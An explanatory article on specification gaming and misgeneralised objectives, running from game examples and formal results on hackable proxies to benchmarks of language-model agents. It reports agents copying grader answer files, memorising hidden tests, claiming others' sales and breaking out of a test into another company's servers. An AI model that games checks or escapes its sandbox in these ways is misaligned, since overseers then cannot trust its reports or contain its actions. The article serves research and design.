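# Specification gaming and misgeneralised objectives in agents with real-world effects

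## What specification gaming and misgeneralised objectives are

Specification gaming is behaviour by an AI system that scores well on the objective it was given but defeats that objective's purpose. A misgeneralised objective is a goal that matched the rewarded one during training but differs from it in new conditions, where the system still pursues it competently. Most well-known examples come from video games and simulated worlds, where they harm nobody. The same faults can occur in software that sets prices, trades shares, steers a vehicle or works on live computer systems, where they harm other people.

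### One boat and its score

CoastRunners is a video game about a boat race. Most people take the aim to be finishing quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress round the course. Researchers at OpenAI assumed that a high score would mean a well-run race, so they included the game in an internal benchmark for learning programs. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) reports that the program found an isolated lagoon where it could circle repeatedly, knocking over the same three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way round the track. The program scored on average 20 percent more than human players without finishing the race.

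The program steering the boat is an *agent*, a system that chooses a series of actions in pursuit of an objective. Its *policy* is the rule by which it picks an action in each situation. The agent learned its policy through *reinforcement learning*, which is training by trial and error in which behaviour that earns a higher score becomes more likely. That score is called the *reward*, and here it is the game's points. The researchers' *intended objective* was a boat that raced well. An intended objective also includes limits nobody thought to write down, such as obeying the law. The points were a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for what the researchers wanted. A gap between the stated reward and the intended objective is called *reward misspecification*.

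Proxy rewards are often hard to avoid. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of NetHack, a dungeon game in which winning is easy to detect but so rare that an agent rewarded only for winning would have nothing to learn from. Researchers therefore usually train agents on the game's score, and in a 2021 competition many high-scoring agents stayed on the early levels killing monsters. The paper also points out that the boat agent would probably not have learned to circle if the course had lacked the lagoon or its targets had been placed slightly differently. So one has to judge a reward by the behaviour it would reinforce in the environment where the agent will act.

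Rudner and Toner (2021), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, distinguish what the designer wants (the ideal specification), what the designer writes down (the design specification) and what the system does in use (the revealed specification). The boat's designer wanted it to race well but rewarded a high score, and the boat circled the lagoon endlessly. This failure came from a gap between the ideal and design specifications. But a system's behaviour can also depart from a correctly written reward.

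### Wrong reward or wrong lesson

Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) define *specification gaming* as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. In one of their examples, an agent was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. Its reward was the height of the red block's bottom face, so it flipped the red block over instead. Whether a system finds such a trick depends partly on *optimisation pressure*, meaning how hard and how widely it searches for behaviour that raises its reward. A slightly wrong reward can therefore work well enough for years, then fail when someone installs a better algorithm that finds an intricate solution the old one missed.

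Many papers call all of this *reward hacking*. It is more useful to keep that name for gaming in training or on a scored test, because a system can also game its instructions at work, when no training is going on. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) test for gaming at work in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*. One of their tests gives a sales job to a language-model agent, which is a large language model set up to act through tools such as a browser, email or a payment card. On the last day of the quarter, the agent's valid sales fall short of its quota. Some models reach the quota anyway, for instance by logging a colleague's sale as their own.

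Suppose OpenAI's researchers had rewarded the boat only for crossing the finish line, and that on every training course a row of targets happened to lead there. An agent that had learned to follow targets would collect the full reward. On a course where the targets led into the lagoon, it would steer skilfully into the lagoon and earn nothing. The reward in this example is fine, but in training the agent could earn it equally well by aiming for the finish or by following the targets. The agent would fail after a *distribution shift*, a difference between the conditions of training and those of use, because the targets would no longer lead to the finish.

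*How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards* (Shah, Krakovna and colleagues, 2022) reports a real case of this kind that nobody had designed. An agent had to visit coloured spheres in the correct order, and it trained alongside an expert that did so. The agent learned to follow the expert. When the researchers replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed that too, even though it could observe the negative reward it was receiving.

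Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, offer a definition meant to separate this from mere incompetence. Call the training reward $R$. The agent's objective has misgeneralised if, in new conditions, the agent earns little of $R$ because it still acts capably but appears to optimise some other reward $R'$, as when a game character runs to the end of a level and past the coin that training rewarded it for reaching. "Appears" needs a test, and theirs compares two explanations of the agent's trajectory $\tau$, the record of what it did. On one explanation the system is pursuing some reward function or other, which gives the record a probability of

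$$p_{\rm agt}(\tau) = \sum_{R} p_{\rm agt}(\tau \mid R)\,\eta_{\rm agt}(R)$$

where $\eta_{\rm agt}(R)$ is the weight given in advance to each candidate reward function and $p_{\rm agt}(\tau \mid R)$ is the chance that a system pursuing it would behave like this. The rival explanation treats the system as a "device", a policy with no goal at all, and yields a probability $p_{\rm dev}(\tau)$ by the same sort of sum over possible policies. The objective has misgeneralised when the reward in the new conditions is low and, on average, $p_{\rm agt}(\tau) > p_{\rm dev}(\tau)$.

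A boat that runs into the first buoy on an unfamiliar course also earns a low reward, but this is a plain mistake because no goal explains its path. An agent can also make a mistake by acting on a false belief while pursuing the right goal. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) imagine an agent that overloads a power grid because it is wrongly confident that a region is short of electricity. Langosco and colleagues think misgeneralised objectives might be more dangerous than such mistakes, since a capable agent can use its skill to reach arbitrarily bad states while an incompetent one only has accidents. That seems right about the worst case but less obviously right about the typical one, since an accident with a power grid would also be serious.

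In practice, a designer can classify most cases by checking how much reward the unwanted behaviour earned. The lagoon boat earned a record score, so the score was the wrong thing to reward. The agent that followed the anti-expert earned a negative reward, so the reward was sound but the agent had learned the wrong objective. This distinction helps the designer choose a repair. Rewriting the reward would not help the second agent, because its training never included a bad guide.

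Some failures are hard to classify as either specification gaming or a misgeneralised objective. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI language model trained to be helpful, truthful and harmless, would give advice on how to rob a grocery store. The people rating its answers had been told to put helpfulness first, so this advice might have scored well, which would make it specification gaming. The follow-up post *More examples of goal misgeneralization* reports that InstructGPT's developers, when asked, guessed that some raters would have marked such answers high and others low. It proposes asking whether the raters would have preferred a polite refusal. If so, the objective misgeneralised; otherwise the model was gaming its specification. The post predicts that such questions will get harder as systems grow more complicated. They are harder still for deployed agents, because often nobody is computing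 a reward.

The two faults can also look identical in a language-model agent's behaviour. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) notes that training on feedback may reward the appearance of a correct result instead of a completed task. An agent that reports success on unfinished work may be doing what its raters rewarded, or it may have learned the wrong objective from raters who judged well. Either way, a small error in the objective can affect many later actions in a long task before anyone notices.

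### Whose intention counts

The discussion so far depends on the word "intended", but behaviour alone cannot establish what was intended. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move that shocked expert players and proved pivotal in the game. Krakovna and colleagues put that move on the same spectrum as the flipped Lego block, and admit that they have no objective way to distinguish the two. People welcomed the move but not the flipped block. Technical papers mostly define what is intended by what the people in charge wanted. Amodei and colleagues define an accident by what a human designer had in mind, and Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues count an action as gaming if developers or users did not intend it.

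If a shop owner rewards a pricing agent for profit, the agent may learn that high prices are profitable, perhaps because the shop across the road uses similar software that has learned the same thing. Economists use the term *algorithmic collusion* when pricing software holds prices above the competitive level, with or without an agreement between people. The owner gets the profit they wanted, so nothing has gone wrong by their standard, but customers are paying too much.

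Raji and Dobbe (2024) raise this objection to the 2016 paper in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*. They argue that a reward that benefits whoever deploys a system can be inherently harmful to somebody else, and that those who control the system may know it. Their example is the Netflix Prize, a contest to improve the company's film recommendations that exposed subscribers' viewing records and led to a class action. American law protects such records unusually well, and Raji and Dobbe doubt that the company would have been as willing to compromise without that legal pressure. They observe that screen addiction, which the law covers less, has not yet changed corporate decisions much.

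The same difficulty applies to a standard example of misspecification. Rudner and Toner describe social media platforms whose systems maximise engagement and so learn to show extremist content to the users it engages. They write that the ideal specification would "presumably" have been to maximise engagement without radicalising anyone. But if a company didn't care whether users were radicalised, its reward matched its wishes and there was no misspecification. Rudner and Toner allow for this case, noting that a system with a well-specified objective can still cause harm when its designer is malicious or indifferent.

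It is better to say each time whose standard the behaviour fails than to let "unintended" cover the wishes of everybody affected. Otherwise any outcome somebody dislikes counts as gaming, and engineers can no longer use the term to work out what to fix. If the behaviour fails the owner's standard, the reward or the training needs work. An agent that raises profit by illegal means fails the law's standard whatever the owner wanted, but it has gamed the owner's objective only if the owner wanted to obey the law. If the agent satisfies both the owner and the law while customers lose out, improving the owner's reward will not help them, and the remedy has to come from regulation or from giving them some say. Dharna and colleagues favour the latter in general terms. They want values chosen democratically, through votes or other regular consultation of the people affected, though they concede that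 majority rule then has to be balanced against protection for minorities.

### When actions leave the simulator

The boat could catch fire repeatedly without lasting consequences because training runs in *episodes*, separate attempts that each start afresh. Amodei and colleagues remark that a bad choice in an Atari game loses some points at most, whereas a robot helicopter may fly into the ground. *More examples of goal misgeneralization* describes a small simulated world without resets, where an agent learned to chop trees as fast as it could until none were left. The trees eventually grew back, but under slightly different rules they never would have, and the agent could not have recovered through further learning.

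Dharna and colleagues retell a similar case involving real equipment, in which a reinforcement-learning agent controlled the superheated plasma in a tokamak, an experimental fusion reactor. To the physicists' astonishment, the agent kept the plasma stable by using magnetic coils meant for another purpose, which put heavy mechanical strain on the machine. Nobody had thought to forbid this because no engineer would have done it. The physicists feared the strategy might break the reactor and asked the team not to use it again, and the team removed those coils from the agent's control.

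Some real consequences are less final. Amodei and colleagues point out that a firm can replace a misbehaving advertising system and lose only some revenue for a while. Outside a simulator, though, bystanders can also be harmed. An Uber test car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. The cause was a mistake compounded by poor oversight, not gaming, but Raji and Dobbe stress that companies that test on public roads put pedestrians at risk to collect their data.

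Other people and programs also react. Competitors change their prices, and users change their habits, sometimes because the agent has influenced them. Krakovna and colleagues imagine a traffic system meant to satisfy drivers. It could earn a high reward by giving good directions or by nudging drivers towards destinations that are easier to reach. In the second case, the agent changes the preferences it was supposed to be judged by. More generally, a reward in the real world is represented somewhere, on a computer or in someone's head, and an agent that can act on the world may be able to change that representation.

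Agents acting in the real world can also exploit things outside the setting their designers planned for. In 2002 Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used an evolutionary algorithm, which breeds designs by selection and mutation, to try to produce an oscillator, a circuit that generates a steady signal. According to Dharna and colleagues, the algorithm instead produced a radio that picked up signals from nearby computers. A more serious case occurred in July 2026, when two OpenAI models taking an internal hacking test broke out of it and into the servers of another company, Hugging Face. The forum post *Your AIs don't do what you want this is really bad* classes this as reward hacking.

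### From anecdotes to measurement

Researchers swapped stories like the one about the radio for decades before they treated them as a research subject. In 1994 Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures for speed and got tall, rigid ones that moved fast by falling over. In 2016 *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* turned such failures into a research programme. Amodei and colleagues listed five practical problems, including reward hacking, which they illustrated with a cleaning robot that is rewarded for seeing no mess and so closes its eyes. They mainly argued that wrong objectives have general causes, such as goals an agent can only partly observe, and do not just reflect the incompetence of individual designers.

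Joel Lehman and colleagues then collected examples through an open call to people who work on simulated evolution, and made the contributors co-authors. They concluded in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) that surprises of this sort are common. By 2020, Krakovna and colleagues had about 60 examples from across AI. Misgeneralised objectives got their current name from *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022); Langosco and colleagues had previously called them "objective robustness failures". *AI Finds A Way*, a sequel to Lehman's collection, followed in August 2026 with 26 anecdotes, 16 of them new and first-hand, from the work of over 100 researchers. Several involve large language models, and Dharna and colleagues think these models' broad knowledge of human norms made the problem worse, although it might have been expected to solve it.

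Collections of anecdotes show that specification gaming happens, but they are poor evidence of how often, because people submit the memorable cases. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tried to measure its frequency across eight settings, including the sales job. Every leading model they tested gamed its specification at least some of the time in most settings. Grok 4 did so most often and the two Claude models least. In four pairs of openly available models, the version with further reinforcement learning for reasoning gamed its specification 32 to 170 percent more often than its predecessor. The researchers put a loophole in every setting, so the figures are better for comparing models than for predicting how often an agent will game its specification in ordinary work.

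## Choosing what to reward, and predicting how it will be gamed

A designer setting up an agent starts by choosing a measure, but the things people care about are usually hard to measure. A health system knows what it spent on each patient more precisely than it knows how ill the patient is. A city can measure average speeds with road sensors, but it cannot easily measure how long each person took to get to work. So the designer settles for a proxy, and then has to work out how it will fail.

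A proxy that tracks something well tends to stop tracking it once people try to raise the proxy itself. This is Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about the problem in 1975. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, mention universities that rejected their most qualified applicants to look more selective and improve their ratings. The law doesn't predict which proxies will fail, or how soon.

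### Cost as a stand-in for need

A measure can also be wrong before anyone tries to raise it. Many American health systems run programmes that give extra care to patients with complex needs. Places are limited, so software ranks the patients by risk. In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined one widely used algorithm, which predicted how much each patient's care would cost. Sicker patients generally cost more, but *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* explains that white patients were more likely to seek treatment than equally sick patients from racial minorities, because access to care was unequal. White patients therefore had higher costs, and a Black patient had to be sicker than a white one to get the same score.

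Without the bias, the share of Black patients among those selected for extra help would have risen from 17.7 to 46.5 percent, according to Obermeyer's study as cited in *Ethical Issues of Digital Twins for Personalized Health Care Service*. The algorithm guided care for more than 70 million people in the United States, according to *AI Can Be a Powerful Social Innovation for Public Health*. But Obermeyer's group studied its use at only one academic medical centre, and *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* notes their warning that the findings might not apply elsewhere.

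This is not a case of specification gaming, because the algorithm was a predictor that took no actions and had no way to push up the number it predicted. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* points out that it predicted costs equally well for Black and white patients. A test of its accuracy would therefore have found nothing wrong. Finding the fault required comparing the scores with how ill the patients actually were, separately for each group. An agent with the same measure could do further damage. If a health system rewarded an agent for keeping costs down, the agent could succeed by making appointments harder to get, and the records would then show fewer people in need.

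### Which proxies are safe to raise

Skalse and colleagues wanted to know when a designer can be sure that raising a proxy will never do harm. Let $R_1$ be the true reward and $R_2$ the proxy, and let $J_1(\pi)$ and $J_2(\pi)$ be the totals that an agent following policy $\pi$ can expect to earn on each. The pair is *hackable* if the agent has two policies available, $\pi$ and $\pi'$, such that

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

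An agent that switches from $\pi'$ to $\pi$ then raises the proxy while making the true result worse.

"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a robot that can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Suppose each clean room is really worth 1 point. If the proxy rewards only the attic, then cleaning the attic alone scores 1 and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, although the two rooms are worth twice as much. The proxy is hackable because switching from those two rooms to the attic raises the proxy score while lowering the true value. If the proxy rewards both the attic and the bedroom, no such switch exists among the eight possible combinations of rooms. Roughly, a designer can leave details out as long as the missing ones together are worth no more than the least valuable detail that stays in.

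"Safe" here means only that the robot could not raise its score by making the house worse overall. It could still earn full marks on this proxy and leave the kitchen dirty for ever.

Even this limited safety is lost if the robot can act at random. Suppose it cleans only the attic, on a randomly chosen half of all days. On average, this policy scores 0.5 on the proxy and is worth 0.5. Cleaning only the kitchen every day scores 0 on the proxy and is worth 1, so the proxy ranks the worse policy higher.

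Skalse and colleagues proved that this holds in general. If an agent can follow any *stochastic* policy, meaning one that can choose actions at random, a proxy and a true reward are unhackable only if one of them is trivial, giving every policy the same value, or the two are equivalent, ranking all policies in the same order. Neither case helps a designer much, because an agent can learn nothing from a trivial proxy, and anyone who could write an equivalent one would already know how to rank every policy correctly.

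The reason is easiest to see for an agent that can choose between policies by tossing a weighted coin once at the start, then follow the chosen policy throughout. Suppose the proxy and the true reward agree on which policy is best and which is worst, and both are rescaled so that the worst policy is worth 0 and the best is worth 1. By weighting the coin, the agent can mix these two policies to get any value in between, and each mixture has the same value on both scales. If another policy is worth 0.7 on the proxy but only 0.4 on the true reward, it beats the mixture worth 0.55 on the proxy but loses to it on the true reward, so the pair of rewards is hackable. Avoiding this requires every policy to have the same value on both scales, which makes the two rewards equivalent.

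Some agents decide afresh at every step and cannot remember an opening coin toss, so Skalse and colleagues needed another argument for them. They count how often a policy can be expected to take each action $a$ in each situation $s$, giving later occasions less weight, and write this count as $F^{\pi}(s,a)$. The value of a policy is then a weighted sum:

$$J(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} R(s,a)\,F^{\pi}(s,a).$$

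Each policy is a point in a space of visit counts, and each reward function slopes evenly across that space like a tilted plane. If two planes tilt in different directions, some small step raises one reward and lowers the other. An agent that can adjust its action probabilities slightly in any direction can take that step. Considering only policies that already score close to the maximum on the proxy, or only those that involve very little randomness, does not help, because both restrictions still allow small adjustments.

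Skalse and colleagues proved that for any finite list of policies, there is a proxy that cannot be hacked, even though it is neither trivial nor equivalent to the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects a small oversight in the proof, which also requires that the policies' visit counts do not all lie on a single line.

A shop could apply this by letting its pricing agent choose among ten price lists instead of setting any price it likes. The staff could estimate how each list would affect profit and customers, and check all 45 pairs for a swap. They would need to check because the theorem guarantees only that some safe proxy exists, not that theirs is safe. The shop would also give up any extra profit it might have earned from prices outside the ten lists.

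Designers who train an agent in a simulator rely on a stand-in for the world as well as a proxy for the goal. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves a result for simulators that matches the one for proxies. Over a large enough set of policies, an imperfect simulator will almost always rank some pair of policies in the wrong order, and in this case even limiting the agent to a finite set of policies is not guaranteed to prevent the error. The damage stays within a chosen limit only if the agent does not plan too far ahead.

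These theorems show that hacking is possible, but not that a particular agent is likely to do it. A proxy counts as hackable if it ranks even one pair of policies in the wrong order, however small the difference and however unlikely the agent is to find them. Some of these misrankings are unlikely to matter in practice. For example, a dishwashing robot might in principle solve climate change and get no reward because it washed no dishes, but Skalse and colleagues think it very unlikely to discover how while learning to wash them. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls their definition clearly too restrictive, and they describe hackability as "far from a guarantee of hacking". The main theorem rules out a useful proxy that is safe however hard an agent searches, but whether a particular agent will find the bad policies depends on how much it searches.

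### How a rare exploit becomes the usual result

Suppose a company rewards a customer-service agent with satisfaction scores. The agent already knows how to give good service, which scores 14 on this proxy and is worth 14 to the company. An exploit, such as handing out refunds that nobody is owed, scores 20 on the proxy but is worth −30 to the company. Each time the agent tries something new, it has a 0.001 chance of finding the exploit, and it always keeps the highest-scoring behaviour so far. After $n$ tries, the chance that it has found the exploit is $1 - 0.999^n$.

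| Tries | Chance of having found the exploit | Expected proxy score | Expected true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% | 14.06 | 13.56 |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | 17.79 | −13.82 |
| 5,000 | 99.3% | 19.96 | −29.70 |

A manager who watched only the satisfaction scores would see steady improvement, even though the expected true value drops below zero after about 380 tries. A trial run of ten tries would miss the exploit 99 times in 100. The change is also more abrupt for any one agent than it is in the averages, because the agent's true value goes from 14 to −30 in a single step.

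The example leaves out that real agents get better at the work. If this agent learned to give honest service that scored 21 on both measures, it would have no reason to use an exploit that scored 20. Greater ability can therefore make gaming more or less likely, depending on whether it helps the agent more with finding exploits or with doing the job.

### Sudden failures in simulation

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested how agents trained on faulty rewards perform as they become more capable. They wrote nine faulty proxy rewards across four simulated settings: road traffic, an epidemic, blood glucose control in a diabetic patient, and the Atari game Riverraid. They trained agents on each proxy, varying mainly the size of the agents' neural networks, and scored the agents on the true reward. For five of the nine proxies, the true reward fell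 as the networks grew, and in four of those five it fell suddenly.

The clearest case is a highway that cars join from a side road. The agent controls some of the cars, and a standard model of human driving controls the rest. The true reward depends mainly on short commutes, but the proxy rewards high average speed, which sounds equivalent. Cars already on the highway have to brake a little when another joins. Agents with small networks learned to join smoothly and slow the others only slightly. Agents with larger networks learned to stop their own cars on the ramp and never join. The highway cars no longer had to brake, and because they greatly outnumbered the stopped cars, the average speed rose. But the average commute got much longer because the people in the stopped cars were stuck.

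An invented example shows how average speed and average commute time can rise together. Suppose there are 20 cars on the highway and one on the ramp, each with 3 kilometres to go. If the ramp car joins, all 21 travel at 25 metres per second and arrive in two minutes. If it stops, the other 20 travel at 30 metres per second and arrive in 100 seconds. The average speed rises to 28.6 metres per second, even counting the stopped car's speed as zero. But if the stopped car takes an hour to arrive, the average commute rises to nearly four and a half minutes.

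Pan and colleagues sort their nine proxies by the kind of mistake in each. Four measured the right things but weighted them wrongly. With larger networks, the true reward fell in only one of these, although longer training did harm in another. Four more replaced one concept with another, such as using average speed in place of commuting time, and the true reward fell in three. The remaining proxy measured speed only near the junction, and the true reward fell there too. Nine cases are too few to establish a rule, but they suggest checking whether a proxy measures the right thing before tuning its weights.

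Some of the five failures are more convincing than others. In the epidemic simulation, the proxy covered health and the economy but ignored political consequences. The more capable agents introduced restrictions early, which kept both hospital use and the average level of restrictions low. Pan and colleagues count this as a failure because strict rules without visible illness might provoke unrest. In the glucose simulation, the more capable agents lowered the patient's medical risk by using more insulin. Many doctors would call that a success, and it is a failure only for a patient who cannot afford the insulin. The highway failure is more convincing because hardly anyone wants a traffic system that leaves cars stuck on the ramp.

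A designer who checks that the proxy and the true reward rise and fall together can still miss gaming. Pan and colleagues found a positive correlation in most cases, including some where the agent went on to game the proxy. A correlation mostly reflects the agent's behaviour at the time, which may not yet include the exploit. The correlation was negative only in the highway case, where the check would have given a warning.

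### Whether stronger systems game more

Pan and colleagues trained their agents from scratch on each faulty proxy. Most agents that companies now deploy are language models trained elsewhere, on tasks the user never sees. Researchers test these models by giving them work that contains a shortcut and counting how often they take it. Studies from 2025 and 2026 disagree about whether the rates rise from each generation to the next, as they should if stronger systems game more.

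The most consistent finding links a model's training to how often it takes shortcuts. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on long tasks with several steps, such as searching a computer service's logs for signs of a fault. In one run, OpenAI's o3 model was supposed to work through a 50-megabyte log, but it found a file of answers prepared for the grader and copied them. The paper also compared DeepSeek-V3, which had learned mainly from worked examples, with DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which was built on the same base but had learned through reinforcement learning. V3 took shortcuts in 0.6 percent of cases (95 percent confidence interval 0.1 to 2.6) and R1-Zero in 13.9 percent (10.0 to 18.5). The intervals do not overlap, so chance is a poor explanation for the difference. But the two models differed in everything after the shared base, so the comparison cannot show that reinforcement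 learning alone was responsible.

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared models before and after this training and also found that gaming increased, though by much less. In one of their four pairs, DeepSeek-V3 and R1, a relative of R1-Zero, the rate of gaming rose by 56 percent, compared with a 23-fold increase in Thaman's figures. Across the pairs, gaming rose by an average of 301 percent on coding tasks and 43 percent on other tasks. All of these models had practised on mathematics and coding problems, so they may have picked up habits that carry over only partly to other work. Some of the rise also reflects greater competence, since the models without this training sometimes could not get far enough into a complicated task to game it.

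A model's training predicts how often it will cheat better than its general ability does. In Thaman's standard tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest success rate, 88.5 percent, and never took a shortcut. OpenAI's o3 succeeded almost as often, at 87.9 percent, but took shortcuts in 11.8 percent of cases. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) altered programming tests to contradict the written instructions, so a model could pass only by cheating. The results again differed between companies. More capable models generally cheated more, but among Anthropic's models, the newer and more capable Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older Sonnet 3.7.

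*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict the idea that more capable models game more, but its measure of gaming also counts honest failures. Zhao and colleagues asked agents to write 30 substantial programs, from a small data reader to an operating-system kernel. The agents could see one set of tests, which checked each feature separately. A hidden set checked whether the features worked together, as the instructions required. Zhao and colleagues treat the difference between the two pass rates as a measure of reward hacking, and they found smaller differences for stronger models. One agent did cheat, by writing a 2,900-line "compiler" that had memorised the tests. But an agent that tries and fails to make the features work together produces the same difference. Stronger models fail in this way less often, so the difference could shrink even if they cheated just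 as much.

The gap between scores on visible and hidden tests matters to someone who commissions software, whatever caused it. In the worst tenth of runs, the gap grew by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in program size. Giving the agents more attempts did not reliably close it, and in some settings the worst cases got worse with further search, much as in the customer-service example.

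Finding a shortcut and taking it are separate steps, and ability affects them differently. In *CheatBench*, Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026) hid clues to ready-made answers in ten kinds of work, including mathematics, protein design and business documents. They did not count merely finding a clue as cheating. On matched tasks, the older GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro found fewer clues than current models and followed up fewer of those they found. Among nine current agents, the overall cheating rate ranged from 11.2 percent for Claude Opus 5.5 to 77.9 percent for Grok 4.7. That range is too wide for ability to explain, since all nine are recent models. In a separate comparison across nine kinds of work, which left out flattery of the user, Claude Opus 5 averaged 48.8 percent and its successor, Opus 5.5, averaged about 11 percent.

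This drop between neighbouring versions suggests that a developer can reduce gaming without making a model weaker. Luo, Luu and colleagues examined 3,810 successful runs on existing benchmarks in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) and found even larger swings. On one set of software repairs, confirmed cheating rose from 2 percent of the tasks solved by GPT-5.1 to 68 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, then fell to zero for GPT-6 Astra. Among Anthropic's models, the share rose from 24 percent for Claude Opus 4.7 to 73 percent for Fable 5, then fell to 11 percent for Fable 5.1. In most cases of cheating, the model looked up the official repair in the project's version history. Luo and colleagues do not attribute the fall to better behaviour, because they could not confirm that every model had the same access to that history.

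Phan and colleagues found evidence of this improvement in software repair, but not in some other tasks. GPT-6 Astra did not cheat on their software repairs either, and Fable 5.1 cheated on only 10 percent of them. But Astra cheated on 90 percent of the mathematical research tasks and all of the tedious calculations, and Fable 5.1 cheated on all the business documents. Plausibly, developers have trained their models not to use a well-known trick in a well-known kind of test, and this training has not generalised far. A company that wants an agent for its accounts would learn little from the agent's good record on software.

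Models also tend to game harder tasks more often. Thaman made harder versions of the tasks without adding shortcuts, and gaming rates rose for all 13 models. The rate for Claude Opus 4.5 went from zero to 1.2 percent, and for R1-Zero from 13.9 to 22.3 percent. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), which used text-based games, reports that gaming increased with difficulty for most of the five models tested. This fits the customer-service example, where the exploit is attractive only while honest work scores less. A test that was hard for last year's model may be easy for this year's, so two studies can disagree about how ability affects gaming because one used easier tasks.

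Small details of a test can affect cheating more than the choice of model does. In experiments by Zhong and colleagues, GPT-5 cheated on 92 percent of one set of problems when given loose instructions, but on only 1 percent when told to stop and report any faulty test. When Phan and colleagues changed the software that connects a model to its tools, the cheating rate for one model, Muse Spark 1.3, rose from 41.6 to 96.6 percent. More thinking time has a weaker effect. All six models that Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tested gamed more at a high thinking setting than at a low one, but for three of them the difference was within the margin of error.

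*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) examines two earlier experiments on reward hacking and rates the evidence as only "weakly plausible", partly because the conditions were artificial. That rating now looks too cautious about whether models game at all, because the newer benchmarks cover a wider range of tasks and show much higher rates of gaming. But their conditions are also artificial, so the percentages are still a poor guide to how often models will game in ordinary work. The evidence suggests that training that rewards scores tends to increase gaming and that more capable models can find more ways to game. Whether they do so depends heavily on the task and on what else their developers trained them to do, so the evidence doesn't support the broader claim that stronger systems game more.

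### Questioning a measure before use

A designer can catch many bad measures with a few hours of work, even though they cannot prove that a useful proxy is safe or rely on a model's reputation. Suppose a housing association wants an agent to schedule tenants' repairs, and plans to reward it for a short average time between a tenant's report and the closing of the job.

1. Write down what the measure stands for and who suffers if it stops standing for that. The association wants working boilers and dry walls. If the average misleads, the tenants suffer, while the managers see good figures.

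2. Ask how somebody who cared only about the number would improve it most cheaply. They could close jobs before the repair was done, or make it harder for tenants to report anything. Repair staff are good people to ask, since they know which tricks already exist.

3. Look for two policies that the measure ranks the wrong way round. Fixing 100 dripping taps within a day and leaving one flooded flat for 90 days gives an average of less than two days. Finishing every job in three days gives a worse average and a much better service. A single pair like this is enough to send the measure back, for instance to add a limit on the longest wait.

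4. Compare rival measures with the real thing on a small sample, separately for different groups of people. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* did this for the choice between total costs, avoidable costs and chronic illnesses, using 1,024 patients, 3 percent of the available data. The association could visit fifty flats with closed jobs and see what had been repaired. It should include tenants who find it hard to complain, because their problems are the likeliest to be missing from the records.

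5. Take away the choices that make the worst results possible. If only the tenant can close a job, the agent cannot gain by closing it early. This is usually easier than writing a penalty for every abuse, though the agent may still find ways to press tenants into agreeing.

6. Test the agent on work as hard as it will meet in use, and let it search at least as long as it will be able to later. Keep one measure out of the reward, such as how often tenants report the same fault again. If closing times improve while repeat reports increase, stop the trial and go back to the measure.

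## Testing which objective an agent has learned

Even if the housing association finds a measure that passes all these checks, the agent it trains may learn a different objective, because two objectives can lead to the same behaviour throughout training. To find out which one the agent learned, somebody has to test it in a situation where the two would lead to different behaviour.

### Moving the coin

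In the video game CoinRun, a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin, which is worth 10 points and is the only way to score. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 levels with varied layouts, but the coin always lay at the far right, next to a wall. They then tested the agents on levels with the coin in a random place. The agents still dodged enemies and cleared obstacles, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. By the researchers' definition, the agents' objective had misgeneralised. The result was consistent when the researchers repeated the training from ten random starting points.

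The agents had learned a little about the coin, since they missed it less often than an agent that couldn't see it and only bumped into it by chance. They had learned from the varied layouts how to handle unfamiliar levels, but not what to look for there. When the researchers put the coin in a random place in just 2 percent of the training levels, agents became much more likely to go for it in the test, and randomising its place in more levels helped further.

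Adding a little variety to the training environment doesn't always stop an agent from learning the wrong objective. Researchers trained an agent in a maze game where the cheese was always in the top right corner, and it learned to go to the corner. They then trained agents with the cheese anywhere within a small region around that corner, so that going to the corner no longer worked perfectly. The agents kept relying on location until the region was made quite large.

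In another game, agents needed keys to open chests, and only opening a chest earned reward. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so an agent did well by picking up every key it could. The test levels had twice as many keys as chests. Agents went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of the keys were useless. Some got stuck trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which only showed the keys they were already carrying.

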